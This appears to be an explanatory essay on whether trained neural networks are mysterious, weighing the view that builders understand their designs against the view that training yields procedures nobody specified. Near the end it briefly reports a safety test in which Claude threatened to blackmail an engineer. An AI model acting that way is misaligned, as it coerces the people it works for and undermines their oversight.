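# Whether surprising behaviour in engineered neural networks shows that their workings are mysterious

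## What engineers write and what training fills in

A neural network is a computer program that produces its output by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. Some networks sort photographs or play chess, and others, called language models, write text. Engineers write the code that defines and trains a network, and they can read every number inside it once it is trained. The trained network still often does things they did not expect.

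People draw opposite conclusions from these facts. Some argue that nobody understands a network that does things its makers neither foresaw nor can explain, so its workings are mysterious. Others, including Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that people do understand the network because they designed its parts and wrote down what the whole is for, and that talk of black boxes is a mistake or a sales pitch. Both arguments depend on what "understand" and "mysterious" mean, and on the plainer question of what people put into a network and what gets there some other way.

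### A unit, a layer and one step of training

A unit takes some numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

a = f(z)

The result, a, is the unit's activation, the number it passes on. The function f is the nonlinearity. A common textbook choice is the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

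A unit only multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a bias, and applies a function such as the sigmoid to the sum. The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.87, and the sigmoid of 0.87 is about 0.70.

But what a unit computes depends on its weights and bias. For example, a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, might use a simpler rule than the sigmoid, outputting 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both weights at 1 and the bias at −1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Changing only the bias, to −0.5, makes it output 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or" with the same formula and wiring.

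Engineers arrange units in layers. The first layer takes the input, the next takes the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. The nonlinearity lets later layers build on what earlier ones have computed. Without it, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) opens with Alan Turing's 1948 remark that such machines "can behave in a very complicated manner" when they have many units.

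People choose the network's architecture, which is the layout of its units and operations. Training sets the weights by automatically and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce error on examples or to raise a reward. (Weights and biases together are called "parameters", though "weights" commonly covers both.) The usual method is gradient descent, and a single step of it can be written out in a few lines.

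Suppose the right answer for the three inputs above was 1, and the unit gave 0.70. Engineers pick a formula, called the loss, that scores how bad an answer is. A standard one for this case is minus the natural logarithm of the output, which is about 0.36 here and would be 0 for a perfect answer. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone went up a little. With a sigmoid and this loss, the slope is (output − target) × input. For the first weight that is (0.70 − 1) × 0.5, or about −0.15. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss, so the training program raises it.

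A step size of 1 is far larger than engineers normally use, but it makes the change easy to see. The weights move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to about 0.35, 0.48 and 0.93, and the bias, which behaves like a weight whose input is always 1, moves from 0.5 to about 0.80. For the same inputs, the output is now 0.79 instead of 0.70, and the loss has fallen to 0.23. A person chose the loss, the step size and the example, but the training procedure calculated the new weights and bias.

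In a network with many layers, the slopes for the early weights take more work to calculate, because those weights affect the output only through the layers after them. The training program calculates these slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards, layer by layer. The principle is the same as for the single unit, and the program repeats the step a great many times.

### How a language model produces its next word

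A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token corresponds to a list of numbers. To continue a text, the program looks up the lists for the tokens so far, passes them through the layers and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If only three tokens were possible and their scores were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

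Training starts from random weights. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes it, the model gets a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and then a separate algorithm nudges the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. People are about as involved in it as a gardener is in the growth of a tomato plant, which is why engineers are said to grow these systems. The loss can be the one from the single unit above, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A later round of training turns this general text predictor into a chatbot, partly by having it predict examples of how a good chatbot answers.

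In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges reduces the recipe for a neural network to matrices (grids of weights), gradient descent and an objective, and points out that somebody must understand all three or there would be no network. But nobody can work out from the training code what poem a model will write on request. Each word of the poem depends on every word of the request, the words before it, a small random factor and the exact values of the weights.

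### What people choose and what they leave open

Engineers choose the architecture, the training data and the training objective (the loss or reward). They also choose the optimiser, which is the exact rule for turning slopes into changes in the weights, and its step size.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for a language model whose weights anyone can download, summarises the design in about twenty lines. The summary includes 93 layers, a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, 896 "experts" (blocks of units, of which 16 run for any given token, plus two that always run) and the name of the nonlinearity. Training set the model's 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of which are active for each token. Reading out all the weights at one per second would take almost 89,000 years. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

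People fix the number of weights exactly. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the calculation for a smaller model of the same general type. Each expert has 9,977,856 weights, which follows from two chosen widths (2 × 2,688 × 1,856). A layer has 128 of these experts plus a shared one twice the size, and there are 23 such layers, so the experts have 29,833,789,440 weights in all. The remaining parts bring the total to 31,749,975,232, of which 172,032,000 come from adding 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary. Anyone with the design can do this arithmetic before training begins, but no comparable arithmetic gives the value of even one weight. The only known way to get a good set of values is to run the training.

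People also don't specify the procedure that the weights carry out. The computer scientist Alon Zakai, who publishes as kripken, gives the example of a network that learns chess. Its builders pick the low-level mathematics and supply examples of positions with the right answers. They don't specify whether it should memorise positions or calculate moves, or how many moves ahead it should calculate. If the network does calculate moves, it uses a learned mechanism, which is a procedure carried out by weights that training found and no person specified. A designed mechanism is one that a person specified and built in, such as the rule for multiplying inputs by weights.

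Several procedures can fit the same training examples, and what a network does on other inputs depends on which one training happened to find. For example, kripken notes that a network trained on the games of a player who only ever looks two moves ahead might learn to do the same, but might just as easily memorise the games. It would then look like a two-move player on those positions and play much worse on any others.

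Publishing everything doesn't close this gap. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights, whose makers released the weights, training code, training settings and data mixtures. This is close to a complete record of what people decided, and from it an outsider can learn as much as the makers know about how the model came to be. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) takes up a distinction that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew in 2019: a model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, or because it is too complex for anyone, including its owner, to understand. A program that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending is the first kind, since its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. Kimi K3 is the reverse case, opaque because of its complexity rather than secrecy. Both systems have opacity, meaning that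 their users or makers do not know their relevant workings, but publishing a system's files removes only the kind that comes from secrecy.

### Marr's three levels

The cognitive scientist David Marr proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the task the system performs. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations it uses to do so. The implementation level concerns the physical or mathematical parts that carry out those steps.

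kripken illustrates the levels with a chess program of the old kind, one that people wrote line by line. Its purpose is to pick good moves and win. Its implementation is code in a language such as C++, which a compiler turns into binary instructions for a processor. (The levels are a simplification. The C++ and the processor could count as two levels, and the boundaries are not always crisp.) In between there are many options. The program might store a list of known positions and their outcomes, which helps in openings and endgames. It might search ahead, looking at captures first and scoring the resulting positions by a rule of thumb that gives a knight 3 points and a rook 5. It might do both.

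The middle level is the one that matters to someone trying to beat a chess program. Knowing that the machine plays chess doesn't help, and neither does physical access to the computer. But if the program searches only three moves deep, an opponent can prepare a threat that takes effect on the fourth. If it relies entirely on stored positions, a few odd moves will lead to a position it hasn't stored, and it will blunder. A sensible opponent who had the source code would search it for facts like these.

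A programmer chose the search depth in the hand-written program and could point to the line where it was set. For a trained network, people write down the purpose (as an objective) and the implementation (as an architecture), but training produces the algorithmic level, which is the procedure the weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out that procedure afterwards. Researchers can read every weight and record every activation, but according to Quanta Magazine, these numbers "don't add up to an explanation."

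How much that matters is open to argument. kripken grants that knowing a system's goals and parts is a real and important kind of understanding, and that one can understand a system without knowing everything about it. The claim is only that understanding comes in degrees, and that gaps in understanding a chess engine, or an app that counts carbohydrates for diabetics, can lose someone money or harm their health.

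### Three meanings of "mysterious"

When people call neural networks mysterious, they may mean that nobody has explained them yet, which is a modest claim about the present state of research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this claim when it calls the interpretation of networks with billions of parameters "an unsolved problem". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes much the same view, describing networks as "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings elude understanding. Something that is mysterious in this sense can later be explained. kripken holds that a great deal about networks is unexplained but sees no reason to think any of it is unsolvable.

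A stronger claim is that people cannot explain these networks, now or ever. Gyges predicts that this will be true of some systems, arguing that training tends to find the simplest solution it can, but a complicated problem may have no simple solution. If a network were so well optimised that nothing in it was wasted, the shortest account of its behaviour would be the network itself, and if it were also very large, nobody could hold that account in mind. The prediction depends on networks being optimised to that degree, and nobody has shown that today's networks are anywhere near that compact.

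The word can also suggest that a network does something beyond known physical or mathematical operations. The way engineers build networks rules this out. Every step from input to output is multiplication, addition or some other function that an engineer wrote into the code, so even a startling output is not evidence of anything more. This doesn't refute the other two claims, because a person can know every operation in a long calculation and still not know what the calculation as a whole is doing.

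None of these writers defends this last meaning, and those who stress how little anyone understands make a point of rejecting it. Gyges says gradient descent is just some math. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that calls neural networks a black box "we can't seem to open", also says that a neural net "isn't magic, just a program". kripken sees "nothing metaphysical" in learning new things from a network. The nearest thing to a defender is a type of enthusiast kripken describes without naming anyone. These enthusiasts hint that networks contain something as special as human thought, and move from "we don't know how they work" to "so they could be conscious". kripken agrees that we don't know how networks work but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow.

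## The view that builders already understand these machines

Guest and colleagues reject even the modest claim that nobody has yet explained how neural networks work. The subtitle of their preprint, which came out in May 2026, is "Mysterianism about Known Mechanism is Mysticism", and they call talk of black boxes "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". Their argument runs roughly like this:

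1. People know the structure of a network because they designed and built it. They chose the units, the connections between them and the operations that each unit performs.
2. People know what the network is for, and they know the mathematical function they are asking it to approximate. For a network that sorts photographs, that function takes each photograph to its correct label.
3. People understand a single unit. A network is a large number of such units, and nothing mysterious enters when engineers add more of them.
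4. What people do not understand is the data that the network stores, often in compressed form. Those data come from the world, which is full of things nobody understands, so this is ignorance about the world and not about the machine.

On this view, people can understand a network without being able to predict what it will do, just as experts understand pendulums whose motion they cannot predict. The case is strong because no one in the dispute denies that people know a network's structure and purpose. Someone who has the complete plan of a machine and knows what it is for seems entitled to ask what else there is to know.

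Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, argued along similar lines in Communications of the ACM in 2023. Hill was answering Matt Welsh, who had written in the same magazine that nobody understands how large AI models work. People who look inside a network that recognises dogs in photographs are puzzled when they can't find a unit that stands for a wet nose or for fur. Hill sees no reason why there should be such a unit. A person may recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head without being able to say so, and a machine could sort images by properties for which people have no words. Hill calls a deep network a "white box" whose results people can't force into their familiar concepts.

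That is a good argument against one way of looking for an explanation, but it doesn't explain how the network distinguishes dogs from other things. Hill mentions that image recognition is prone to spurious associations between a subject and its background. Anyone who wants to use the network needs to know whether it is relying on the dog or on the lawn, and that question has an answer even if the answer doesn't involve features people would name, such as a nose.

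### Mysterianism

The word in the preprint's subtitle comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn associates the view with himself and the linguist Noam Chomsky, and complains that the label makes them sound like mystics. They argue that the brain, like any evolved organ, can do some things and not others, so a question may have an ordinary answer that human minds are not equipped to reach. McGinn calls this "cognitive closure". On this view, calling something a mystery states a fact about human psychology and doesn't imply that the thing itself is unreal or supernatural.

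Guest and colleagues define mysterianism more narrowly, as the idea that people cannot understand the human mind. They think it makes no sense to apply this idea to neural networks, because engineers have the whole plan of a network, whereas nobody designed the mind or has a plan of it. One of McGinn's own tenets, that mechanism provides "the base standard for human intelligibility", gives their view some support. If people can understand anything, they should be able to understand a mechanism they built themselves.

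But many of the people they criticise are not mysterians. kripken quotes two of the preprint's examples. One describes AI models as minds "that no one – not even their creators – can understand", which comes close to McGinn's view because of the word "can". The other is only that "we do not understand how they work", a modest claim about the present state of research. Calling it mysterianism makes it sound more extravagant than it is.

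*AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) discusses an article by Chandra Sripada, who suggests that language models and humans may converge on some of the same principles, so that AI could help explain human abilities. For that to happen, someone first has to find out what the models' principles are, which would be unnecessary if the builders already knew them.

### Knowing what we make

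The idea that builders understand what they build is old. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that we can fully know only what we have made. On this principle, God knows nature because God made it, and people know mathematics because they invented it. The computer scientist Blackwell (2017) similarly writes that computer scientists "do not study nature, but only what we make ourselves". Guest's web page *Critical AI* opens with Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine could originate nothing and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

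Joseph Weizenbaum reached a similar conclusion through ELIZA, the chatbot he built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA responded mostly by repeating people's own words with small changes. If someone typed that they were very unhappy these days, it could ask how long they had been very unhappy these days. In his 1966 paper on the program, Weizenbaum wrote that once a program's workings are explained plainly enough, its magic crumbles, leaving a collection of procedures that anyone can follow. He had reason to want to dispel that magic, since he was alarmed by how quickly people attributed agency to automated systems, according to Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*.

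Weizenbaum could dispel ELIZA's mystery because he had written its rules and could point to the one behind any reply. The builders of a trained network can't do this from their plans, which don't contain the rules. Lovelace's remark doesn't fit such networks well either. Engineers know how to order a machine to adjust its weights, but they often use training because they don't know how to order it to recognise a dog or write a poem.

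One can accept Vico's principle and still reject the conclusion that Guest and colleagues reach. If knowledge comes from making, people know only as much of the machine as they specified, and they didn't specify the weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the premise that "we did not design these systems" and infers that researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) says the real puzzle is that people are trying to explain phenomena that they have themselves, "in a literal sense, created".

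### From one unit to many

The preprint's argument about units relies on a comparison with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose a teacher wants to predict from a student's hours of study, x, whether the student will pass an exam. The formula for the probability of passing is:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = (x − μ)/s

μ is the number of hours of study that gives a 50% chance of passing, and s sets how gradually the chance rises. If μ is 10 and s is 2, a student who studies for 14 hours has about an 88% chance. A sigmoid unit with a single input, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −5 computes the same function.

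Statisticians understand logistic regression. Guest and colleagues ask what is supposed to be different when a network has hundreds or thousands of units that each do basically this calculation.

A single neuron and a network differ in what they can compute. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* grants that a single neuron "does nothing surprising or mysterious", but also notes that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that connected model neurons can perform every logical function. The classic example of a function that a single unit can't perform is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

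Take a threshold unit, which outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 if it is not. To compute exclusive-or, its weights and bias would have to meet four conditions, one for each pair of inputs:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights and bias satisfy all four conditions. The same proof applies to a logistic regression that answers "yes" when its probability is above one half, because the sigmoid is above one half exactly when z is above zero.

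Three units in two layers are enough. The first layer consists of the "or" and "and" units from the earlier example, with weights of 1 and biases of −0.5 and −1.5 respectively. The output unit gives "or" a weight of 1 and "and" a weight of −1, and has a bias of −0.5.

| Inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
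| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The network as a whole does something that none of its units could do alone, yet anyone who has followed the table knows what each unit contributes and why the answer comes out right. So a machine can have abilities that its parts lack without being mysterious.

kripken makes much of the same gap on a larger scale. A single logistic regression can't even identify the legal moves in chess, while a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function as closely as anyone likes. If it also runs in a loop, as a language model does when it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back, it can in principle carry out any procedure that a computer can. That is a statement about what networks could do. kripken adds that a particular network may be too small, and that nobody knows whether training really searches the whole range of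 procedures.

A laptop can also run any program, but this doesn't make a spreadsheet mysterious, because somebody wrote the spreadsheet. The range of possible procedures matters only when nobody chose among them. Even exclusive-or shows the problem. A second network could have the same layout but different weights. One first-layer unit, with weights 1 and −1, detects "the first input but not the second", and the other, with weights −1 and 1, detects "the second but not the first". Both have a bias of −0.5. The output unit then computes "or". This network gives the same four answers as the first, but if both inputs are 0.6, a case not in the table, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

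Someone could know the layout, the formula for a unit and the function that both networks are meant to compute, and still not know which of the two networks they had. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call a related mistake the "Re-description Fallacy". They argue that it is correct to describe a language model as multiplying matrices or predicting the next token, but that this description can't settle which causal mechanisms produce the model's behaviour.

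Guest and colleagues could answer that anyone can read the weights. That is a complete answer for a network that computes exclusive-or, since reading its nine numbers is enough to understand it. Large networks are more difficult. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes the company Anthropic as saying that its researchers know the exact mathematics of every neuron but don't understand why those operations lead to the behaviour they see.

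kripken grants that, in one sense, someone who understands a single billiard ball understands any number of them. Yet physicists who already knew how individual particles move still learned something new from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave. kripken considers the preprint's use of "understanding" one of several among scientists, not an error. The two sides also differ in their use of "mechanistic", which Guest and colleagues apply to the structure that engineers built and interpretability researchers apply to the procedure that the weights carry out.

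The preprint also argues that there is little of interest to find at that level, because networks are "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations. kripken's counterexample is a language model that correctly summarised a scene about a man named Crevyzik, an invented name that was surely in none of its training text. The model might be parsing the sentence and treating the name as a variable, as algebra treats x, or it might be doing something cruder. kripken thinks the first is more likely but accepts that training may produce only statistical procedures. Nobody has proved either explanation, so the claim that networks provide only correlations is a hypothesis about what they learn, and their design alone can't confirm it.

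### Networks as databases

Guest and colleagues accept that a network contains something people don't understand, namely its data. They compare the network to a database, which in their view only stores data and has no understanding of the world. The same library could exist on paper or in digital form with a language for searching it, and in either form the interesting thing to understand is its contents, not the paper or the search language.

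This view is partly right. A language model can name the capital of France because people wrote about France, and kripken accepts the preprint's point that more data can make a network better. But the data alone doesn't determine what ends up inside a network. For example, larger networks trained on the same chess games often play better.

kripken's explanation is that a network trained on a very large amount of data can't simply store it all. It has to compress the data, and there are many ways to do that. The writer Ted Chiang, whom kripken quotes, gave an example in 2023 in an essay that compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Imagine a file with a million examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink it would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program.

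A file listing every sum of two three-digit numbers would have 810,000 lines. A program could store all the lines, or it could store a short rule for adding digits and carrying. Both would reproduce the file perfectly, but only the rule would give the right answer for two four-digit numbers. Studying the file wouldn't show which method a network trained on it had learned.

Lossy compression, which discards some of the data, works the same way. A chess network might reduce each position to the total point value of each side's pieces, so it would treat any two boards with the same pieces identically, wherever the pieces stood. Reducing positions to these totals stores the games in less space, and it is also how the network would evaluate a new position. For this reason kripken regards "what data does it hold?" and "what procedure does it use?" as the same question.

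In an ordinary database, the search language is separate from the data. People wrote the language and can use it on many different collections. kripken imagines a developer who blurs this separation in a chess database. The database looks up familiar positions, but when a position is not on file, it runs a hidden search of every possible move two levels deep and returns the result. A user can't tell whether an answer came from the records or from the calculation, or how far ahead the calculation went. With a trained network, the developer doesn't know either. Comparing the network to a database therefore relabels its unexplained part as data but doesn't explain it.

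### Selling mystery

The preprint includes an error theory, which is philosophers' term for an account of why people sincerely believe something false. Guest and colleagues say that "understanding" has no technical meaning in the claim that nobody understands neural networks, and that the word has become part of a story used to sell artificial intelligence "through mystification".

Other critics of the industry make related charges. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the field's name began as marketing. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, when he and his co-authors needed a name that would make a mixed set of research problems appeal to their funding agency. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the technology giants of cultivating a myth about super-smart men whose creations most people cannot understand, and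 suggests that the companies now seem to believe it themselves. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, extends the complaint to machines as simple as clocks, which appear to do mental work that people would otherwise do. Guest argues that talk about such machines slows criticism and distorts cognitive science when it obscures the human thinking involved.

A sales motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some companies also have a sales motive to claim that they understand their models. A company that sells diagnostic software to hospitals, for example, would much rather say that it knows how the software works. kripken argues that a chief executive who says "we don't understand" these models may be trying to raise the company's valuation, but that a scientist who says it is being humble about very hard questions.

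The other half of the charge concerns consciousness, where the builders' knowledge is useful. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport discusses a speaker who compares a language model to a baby running "little experiments" to discover what to say, and adds that if the model isn't conscious now, it will be. Newport replies that a trained language model is static, a fixed sequence of operations. The comparison with a growing baby fails because the model's weights stay the same during a conversation. Engineers can tell this without knowing which procedures the model learned in training.

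Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, challenged the same habit of thought. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* describes a tiny network that de Wynter built in the map editor of the strategy game Age of Empires II, where a goat on grass counts as 0 and a goat on a bridge as 1. The network has two gates that compute the opposite of exclusive-or and one "and" gate, and it learns the logical "and". By the same reasoning, the 667,000 people of Greater Boston could run a language model by texting each other the steps of the calculation. Their answers would match the model's, but hardly anyone would say that Boston felt empathy or fear. De Wynter doesn't claim to know whether language models have such traits, but argues that much of the feeling of talking to someone comes from how the model is presented, such as quick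 replies in a familiar chat window.

De Wynter examined 315 AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026 and found that 57% assumed from the start that language models have human-like traits. Among the 47 papers that set out to study such traits, 77% concluded that the models have them. "Human-like" covers much more than consciousness, but the figures support the complaint that people, including researchers, bring these ideas to the machines.

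Still, the Boston example also counts against the preprint's argument about units. Even if every resident understood their own piece of arithmetic and knew what the exercise was for, perhaps nobody could say whether the answer came from a memorised sentence or a chain of reasoning.

Guest and colleagues also have a deeper reason for resisting talk of machine minds, which goes back to Leibniz. Someone who looks inside a brain finds chemistry and physics but no thoughts. They hold that no explanation can bridge this gap, in brains or in engineered systems. kripken agrees that someone who searches a network for thoughts and feelings won't find any, and that this would be a poor reason to say nobody understands the network. But how many moves ahead a chess network calculates has nothing to do with feelings, and nobody knows the answer until someone investigates.

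kripken replies that the leap to consciousness is unsound, but that people do not fully understand how these networks work. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has said that AI models might be conscious. One can doubt this and still believe him about the gaps in the science.

kripken notes one exception. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If he was right, people who don't know which procedures a network carries out can't rule out that it is conscious, and the inference from ignorance to "might be" is sound after all. kripken doesn't find Dennett's position very convincing. But anyone who holds it has a particular reason to want the procedures explained, because on that view they would settle the question.

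## The view that training produces mechanisms nobody designed

In a *60 Minutes* interview in October 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said that people have a rough idea of what a network is doing, but that once it gets really complicated they know no more about it than about what goes on in someone's brain. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, responded with the builders' argument, asking how that could be when the system "was designed by people". "No, it wasn't," Hinton replied. He said that people "designed the learning algorithm", which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". He explained that the algorithm then produces complicated networks from data, and that nobody really understands how these networks do what they do (transcript in CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023).

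The principle of evolution can be stated in one sentence: offspring vary, some leave more offspring than others, and they pass on their traits. Nobody could work out from that sentence how a kidney filters blood. Gradient descent can be described about as briefly, and the description is just as little help in understanding how a particular network recognises a dog. The programme's example was a group of football-playing robots in Google's London laboratory, a project in which Hinton had no part. Engineers set scoring as the goal, and the robots learned how to do it without being programmed to play.

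Hinton's comparison with the brain is looser, because engineers can read every weight in a network but nobody can do the same for the connections in a living brain. But his answer to Pelley doesn't depend on the comparison. He argues that nobody specified the procedure the network carries out.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the same case at greater length in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line, and a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, because a person programmed them to. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake when it is usually accurate.

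Kästner and Crook, two philosophers writing in 2024, describe the organisation of a network as both complex and "machine-learned". Being machine-learned is what distinguishes a network from other large software. A bank's software can also be too complex for any one employee to grasp, but somebody wrote each part of it for a reason. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a complicated machine of that kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, say in the accompanying *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do.

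Yudkowsky and Soares add that research on neural networks has achieved less than one-thousandth of that level of understanding. They admit that they didn't calculate the figure, so it indicates little beyond how strongly they feel. Their comparison with a car's differential is more useful. A differential lets two wheels on the same axle turn at different speeds when the car rounds a corner. Someone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears, so a lecture on quantum fields wouldn't answer the question, even if everything in it were true.

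### The missing procedure

kripken gives the most careful version of the argument in a reply to Guest and colleagues from June 2026. It grants that people know a network's purpose and its arithmetic. But many procedures fit both, and training settles on one without leaving a record of which. Engineers get a file of weights and a log of how the loss fell. Anyone who wants to know the procedure therefore has to investigate the finished network, much as one would investigate something found in nature.

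Two chess networks could have the same architecture and objective, even though one in effect looks two moves ahead and the other looks four. A player who wants to set a trap needs to know which one they are playing. Everything Guest and colleagues list is the same for both networks, so the player can't use it to tell them apart.

The player could still find out by experiment how many moves ahead the network looks. They could set up positions in which the best move pays off after one move, then after two, then three, and note where the network starts to miss it. The positions have to be unfamiliar because the network might have memorised well-known ones. kripken notes that human players can be measured in the same way, and that real chess programs search deeper when they have more time or less confidence in their estimates. The result would be an average, possibly a fraction, and no more mysterious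 than a person's reading speed.

A strong chess player can't rely on memorisation alone. A game can go 197,281 different ways in the first two moves by each side, and the number multiplies with every further move. AlphaZero, a chess system built around a neural network, learned using only the rules and games against itself. Human players have since learned new tactics from it, which its builders could hardly have written into its design.

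kripken's broad definition of an algorithm weakens this argument. It includes any way of processing information, even plain memorisation, so every network uses some algorithm, and showing that a given network does would be no great achievement. The claim becomes interesting only if people can state the procedure and would benefit from knowing it. Search depth meets both conditions, but a collection of ten thousand unrelated rules of thumb might not.

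Researchers may also find tidy procedures because they are looking for them. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the range of algorithms networks could implement "vast and largely unexplored". It warns that scientists who test their methods on simple, hand-picked data may end up with methods that detect only the simple mechanisms they already expected. Finding a mechanism nobody had thought of would be much better evidence that a method works.

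*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the field "The Strange Science" because it applies the methods of natural science to something artificial. Millière and Buckner observe that one can understand a mechanical clock by opening it and watching the mechanism. With a brain or a neural network, researchers have to propose a mechanism and then alter its supposed parts one at a time to see what each contributes.

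### What the universality results prove

Much of kripken's case rests on mathematical results about what networks can do in principle, and people easily read too much into them. The best known is the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as anyone likes.

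A small example shows why. Suppose someone wants a network that squares numbers between 0 and 1. Take nine threshold units. The first outputs 1 when the input x is above 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the second does the same at 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. Call their outputs h₁ to h₉. The output unit simply adds them up with suitable weights and a bias:

output = 0.005 + 0.02h₁ + 0.04h₂ + 0.06h₃ + … + 0.18h₉

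If x is 0.75, the first seven units output 1, and the total is 0.565. The true square is 0.5625. The graph of the network's output is a staircase with ten steps that stays within 0.095 of the curve of x². With 99 units and a hundred steps, the error stays below 0.01. Smaller steps can bring the staircase as close as we like to this or any other continuous curve.

No training took place here, and a person can work out the weights with a pencil. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them. It also concerns only a network's outputs, not how the network computes them. Between 0 and 1, the staircase appears to square its input, but for an input of 2 it still gives 0.905 rather than 4, because nothing in it multiplies a number by itself.

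Other results do concern procedures. A system is Turing complete if it can run any program that any computer can run, given unlimited time and memory. No real machine has those, so laptops don't meet the definition either. A typical language model performs a fixed number of steps in one pass, which is enough only for problems up to a certain size. For this reason, kripken counts such a model as Turing complete only when it runs in a loop. Even then, the amount of text it can take in at once may limit it.

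During training, a small network tends to get stuck with mediocre weights, where every slight change makes the loss worse. This happens less with large networks. kripken thinks it conceivable that, as networks grow without limit, gradient descent never gets stuck and always eventually reaches the best procedure, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

The universality results are therefore not evidence that any particular network does anything clever. That evidence has to come from experiments on trained networks, and researchers have already identified some learned procedures this way.

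### Ignorance without surprise

A more popular version of this view relies heavily on shocking behaviour. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called it an "indisputable truth" that the companies building language models don't know exactly why or how the models work. Its most alarming example was a safety test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to fictional emails. Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair, and Anthropic was unsure why.

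Guest and colleagues can answer this kind of argument with their pendulum example, which would be a strong reply if surprise were the only evidence.

kripken doesn't rely on surprise, and agrees that a program which sometimes crashes may still be one that people understand. The argument from the missing procedure would work just as well for a network that never surprised anyone. If one added three-digit numbers without a single mistake, its builders still wouldn't know whether it had stored the sums or learned to carry.

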